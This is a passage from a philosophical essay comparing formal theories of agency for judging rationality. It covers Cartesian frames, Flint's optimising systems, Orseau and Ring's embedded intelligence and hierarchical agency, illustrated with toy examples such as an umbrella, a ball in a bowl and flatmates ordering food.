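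An agent's powers also depend on remote possibilities. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds a third environment, in which a meteor hits the earth before the woman is born. She can't prevent the meteor, so strictly speaking she no longer controls anything. She can still ensure that if there is no meteor, she has the umbrella, and we can restore her control by assuming there is no meteor. Everyday advice relies on many such assumptions.

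### Comparing frames without choosing one

Garrabrant and colleagues compare frames by asking whether one agent could stand in for another. There is a morphism from frame C to frame D if we can match each option *a* of C's agent with an option *g*(*a*) of D's agent, and each environment *f* of D with an environment *h*(*f*) of C, so that

*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) · *f*

for every *a* and *f*. D's agent is then at least as strong as C's. By this measure, the bystander is the weakest of the four agents in the umbrella example, followed by the woman before she looks outside, the woman at the window, and the woman together with the weather. This ordering doesn't tell us which of them to judge. If we always picked the strongest, we would blame the woman for the rain.

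The theory also covers agents that are parts of other agents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there are only two basic ways to get a smaller agent from a larger one, and that every other way combines them. The larger agent can commit itself by giving up some of its options, or we can externalise some of its choices by moving them into the environment.

The twin robots illustrate both. If we count the pair as one agent, it has four options, one for each combination of cooperating and defecting. If the pair commits to matching choices, two options are left, and this is the frame of the program the robots share. If we externalise the second robot's choice instead, we get the frame of the first robot alone. The program can ensure that both robots cooperate, but the first robot alone can't. Causal and functional decision theorists can agree on all this and still disagree about which frame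 to use for judging what a robot should do.

A Cartesian frame by itself doesn't help predict what the woman will do, and it contains no measure of success. Garrabrant says the theory is about what agents could do, and leaves aside what they do or should do. Garrabrant and colleagues would like to add probabilities over environments, which would let them describe an agent as maximising expected utility. They expect utilities to be easier to add than probabilities. Even with both, we would get a separate judgement of rationality for each frame.

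Frames help with advice and criticism because they show whether an act was available, but availability isn't always enough. Schwarz points out in *The Mystery of Agency* that, in one sense, what someone ought to do seems both to depend on her evidence and to imply that she can do it, but she may not know what she can do. The woman may have forgotten that there is an umbrella at the bottom of her bag. Telling her to use it is good advice because it reminds her that she has it. Criticising her afterwards for not using it is less fair. Both remarks are addressed to her, so both require the frame in which she is the agent.

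Garrabrant has since worked on finite factored sets. According to AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), they are meant to model, for example, how two chess players' moves depend on each other, without treating belief or agency as basic concepts.

### Systems that reach a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) assesses a whole system without dividing it into agent and environment. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way.

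A ball in a bowl is a simple example of an optimising system. Wherever we let go of it inside the bowl, it ends up at the bottom, even if we push it while it is rolling. If we drop it outside the rim, it doesn't. Balls moving around a billiard table are not an optimising system, because if we push one of them, they all come to rest somewhere else.

A tree is a much more robust example. It grows towards its full size whether it starts as a seed, a sapling or a half-grown tree, and it can reach that size in many different shapes. It recovers from losing leaves or a branch, and may even grow a new trunk if cut down at the base. Flint argues that the tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Even the DNA isn't a separate optimiser, because nearly every cell has its own copy, and no copy could do anything without the cell around it and the water and sugar that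 the rest of the tree supplies.

Flint describes such systems along three dimensions. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can survive, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that optimises from the part it works on. Retargetability is whether a tiny change could make the system pursue a different target equally well. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the bowl makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The system also becomes more dualistic, because we can identify the robot as the part that optimises. It becomes easier to retarget too, because reversing one sign in the robot's memory might make it carry the ball up to the rim.

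### Whether we need to find the agent

Kenton and colleagues call Flint's proposal insightful but object that it does not specify which part of the system is the agent. Retargetability doesn't obviously help, since intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome, and most of these variables are not decisions.

Flint would say that there is often no answer to what the agent is. He discusses Daniel Filan's puzzle about a man who is working to make money and would fail without his liver. The man and the economy around him form an optimising system, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the optimiser, just as it would be to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

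The objection doesn't matter much if we only want to predict or measure success. In the bottle-sorting plant, the worker at the tray gets green and brown glass into the right bins, whatever order the bottles arrive in and even if someone mixes them up on the tray. This is true whether or not we count the blurred lens as part of the agent. The owner can also replace the lens and measure how much time the plant saves without deciding what the lens was part of.

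But Flint's approach removes only the boundary inside the system. We still have to say what the system includes, what its target is and which disturbances count. If we leave the worker out of the system, the bottles pile up on the tray and never reach the bins. One reader of the essay complains that it gives no rule for how large the basin must be or how small the target must be.

The approach also doesn't distinguish success from rationality. Nobody would call the ball rational, though it reaches its target every time. *Defining optimization* concedes that nearly any definition of this kind will count very simple systems as optimising, and accepts this but focuses on less boring ones. The approach can also miss optimisation in single choices. John Wentworth, commenting on Flint's essay, describes a program that finds the best value of a function by solving an equation in one step. The program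 seems to be optimising, though it has no obvious path from a wide range of states to a narrower one. Much the same applies to the traveller who works out once whether to take the bus. We can describe her as part of a system that tends to get her to appointments on time, but then we are judging that tendency rather than this morning's choice.

Kenton and colleagues' objection is more serious for advice and criticism. An adviser looks for something close to retargetability, since a few words to the right person can redirect a whole system. But cutting a wire in the robot can also change where the ball goes, and that isn't advice. Someone who takes advice changes course because she sees a reason to, so an adviser has to find a part of the system that can understand reasons. With the tree, the only such part may be the gardener. We can tell her to move a stunted tree into the light, or criticise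 her for planting it in the shade, but neither remark is about the tree's rationality.

### Scoring what we put into the world

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further in one respect by giving a formula for the score. Their model is the radical one that Wyeth and Hutter doubted could be a useful theory of intelligence. In most formal theories, something outside the environment computes what the agent does. Orseau and Ring instead place a string of bits in the environment, which does all the computing, including any that the string does.

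Call the initial string π₁, and let π₂, π₃ and so on be what the relevant part of the world contains at later steps. The value of a history up to step *t* − 1 is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

where the sum runs over everything that πₜ might be. ρ is the probability of each continuation, u is a utility between 0 and 1 for the history so far, and γₜ is the weight on step *t*. The best string is the one with the highest V(π₁) among all strings up to a given length. The formula contains no separate actions or observations.

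Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The string is a patch of cells that includes a pattern they call its heart. The utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards, and moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid may destroy it. Suppose one design gives the heart a 0.9 chance of surviving each step and another gives it a 0.5 chance. If the first step after we place the patch has weight 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, a design with survival chance *s* has the value

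*s*/2 + (*s*/2)² + (*s*/2)³ + … = *s* / (2 − *s*)

The first design therefore scores about 0.82 and the second about 0.33.

We need a boundary only at the start, to say which cells we are placing. After that, as Orseau and Ring point out, the line between the patch and the rest of the grid may blur or disappear. The heart may drift away from its original cells. The utility could even depend on the whole grid, for instance by counting all its live cells, in which case the later π's would include everything. Orseau and Ring say their framework lets people ask formally which part of the computation is the agent and what it means for an agent to die, but they don't answer these questions.

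In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach's definition of intelligence relies on a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. An embedded agent such as Emmy can't step outside the universe to work out how she should think.

The formula supports this complaint, because it describes an ordinary decision problem for the designer. The possible strings are the designer's options, ρ gives the designer's credences, and u gives the designer's utilities. Orseau and Ring come close to saying this when they write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. They add that the programmers are also part of the world. So the agent we can advise is the designer, and the boundary around the designer is taken for granted.

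The formula doesn't have this problem when it is used to measure success. Anyone with a view about how the world will go and what would be good can use it to score the patch, even if nobody designed the patch. The score is an expectation, so a bad design doesn't get a high score just because it was lucky once. But the score may have little to do with whether the thing in the patch is rational. The utility need not appear anywhere inside the patch, so a creature with quite different aims could score well because of how it happens to be built, and one that reasoned perfectly about its own aims could score badly.

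Comparisons can also be unfair. Orseau and Ring observe that once an environment can read an agent's code, no agent can match every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, some environment always gives it no reward and always rewards the others. The agent scores low there because the environment singles it out, however well it reasons. The formula weights environments by how likely the evaluator thinks they are, which reduces the influence of such environments but doesn't exclude them.

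Orseau and Ring's framework provides almost no way to criticize particular acts. They admit that it may be a step backwards for narrow tasks, since it hides the loop of actions and observations and makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. If the heart dies at step 50, we can say another patch would probably have lasted longer, but the formula doesn't identify a mistake at step 49. To find one, we would have to decide what the patch could have done differently at that moment, which would mean drawing a boundary around it again.

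### Several levels at once

We can also keep several boundaries and describe an agent at each level. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, such as companies made of departments and departments made of people. He applies Dennett's intentional stance to each layer and is interested in systems where it is useful to treat at least two layers as agents.

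Kulveit thinks nobody yet has a good formalism for agents made up of other agents. He wants one that uses the same kind of mathematical object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract wouldn't do this, because a contract isn't an agent. He also wants the theory to represent beliefs and goals, including goals that one layer has about another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. He thinks Cartesian frames are a good attempt but suit actions better than beliefs and goals. He hopes a successful theory could describe a whole gaining agency at the expense of its parts, or being kind to them.

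A comment on Kulveit's proposal offers a toy model in which two players' individual choices can have intent but their joint choice can't. We credit a decision with intent if some belief and some utility would make it the single best choice. Each player chooses heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose the toss. Each player's choice can have intent because she may believe, like the man fleeing Death, that her opponent will anticipate heads or tails but can't anticipate a coin. Together, the players produce each of the four results with probability 1/4. Whatever utilities we give the pair, at least one definite result is at least as good as the average of all four, so tossing both coins is never the pair's single best choice. We could therefore assess the choices of two agents here, but the pair isn't a larger agent whose choice we could assess.

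In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) meet the demand for one kind of object by representing every agent, large or small, as a probability distribution over outcomes. The distribution stands for both what the agent expects and what it favours. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. To combine agents, they multiply the agents' probabilities for each outcome, each raised to the power of that agent's weight, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

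Two flatmates who are ordering a takeaway can show how this works. Both like noodles best, but Amy's second choice is pizza and Bill's is curry. They have equal weights:

| | Noodles | Pizza | Curry | Expected welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.54 |
| Bill alone | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.54 |
| Combined by multiplying | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.51 |
| Combined by averaging | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.81 |

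Here, multiplying the members' probabilities makes both better off because it favours what they agree on, while averaging makes both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Multiplying can't either when there are only two possible outcomes. The combined probability of noodles, for example, then lies between the members' own probabilities, and each member gains only if it moves further towards the outcome she already favours, which can't happen for both. With three or more outcomes, multiplying can make everyone better off.

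This lets us ask whether a larger agent serves its members, which is part of what Kulveit wanted. It helps less with judging rationality. The theory uses the same numbers for expectations and wishes, so it can't describe Amy as wanting noodles and wrongly expecting curry, and that is exactly the kind of mistake we would criticise.

The levels need not be nested like a company and its departments. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) places the boundary between levels of a system. The agent's body and its surroundings form one lower level, which several agents can share, and each agent develops in its own way at a higher level. On this view, we have to decide which higher-level processes make up one agent, but not whether a stick is part of the person holding it.

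Describing several levels preserves more of the uses of rationality judgements than either Flint's approach or Orseau and Ring's. In the builder's case, we can predict and criticise the court or its individual members. We can also measure how consistent the court's decisions are and, separately, how often they go against the views of most of its members.

Advice is harder to give at both levels at once. We might tell the court to vote only on the contract and the breach, but it can follow this advice only if the judges do. Two of them think the builder owes nothing, and those two may each have good reason to prefer a vote on damages. A theory of levels can represent this conflict, but the adviser still has to decide whether to address the judges as members of the court or as people with their own views.
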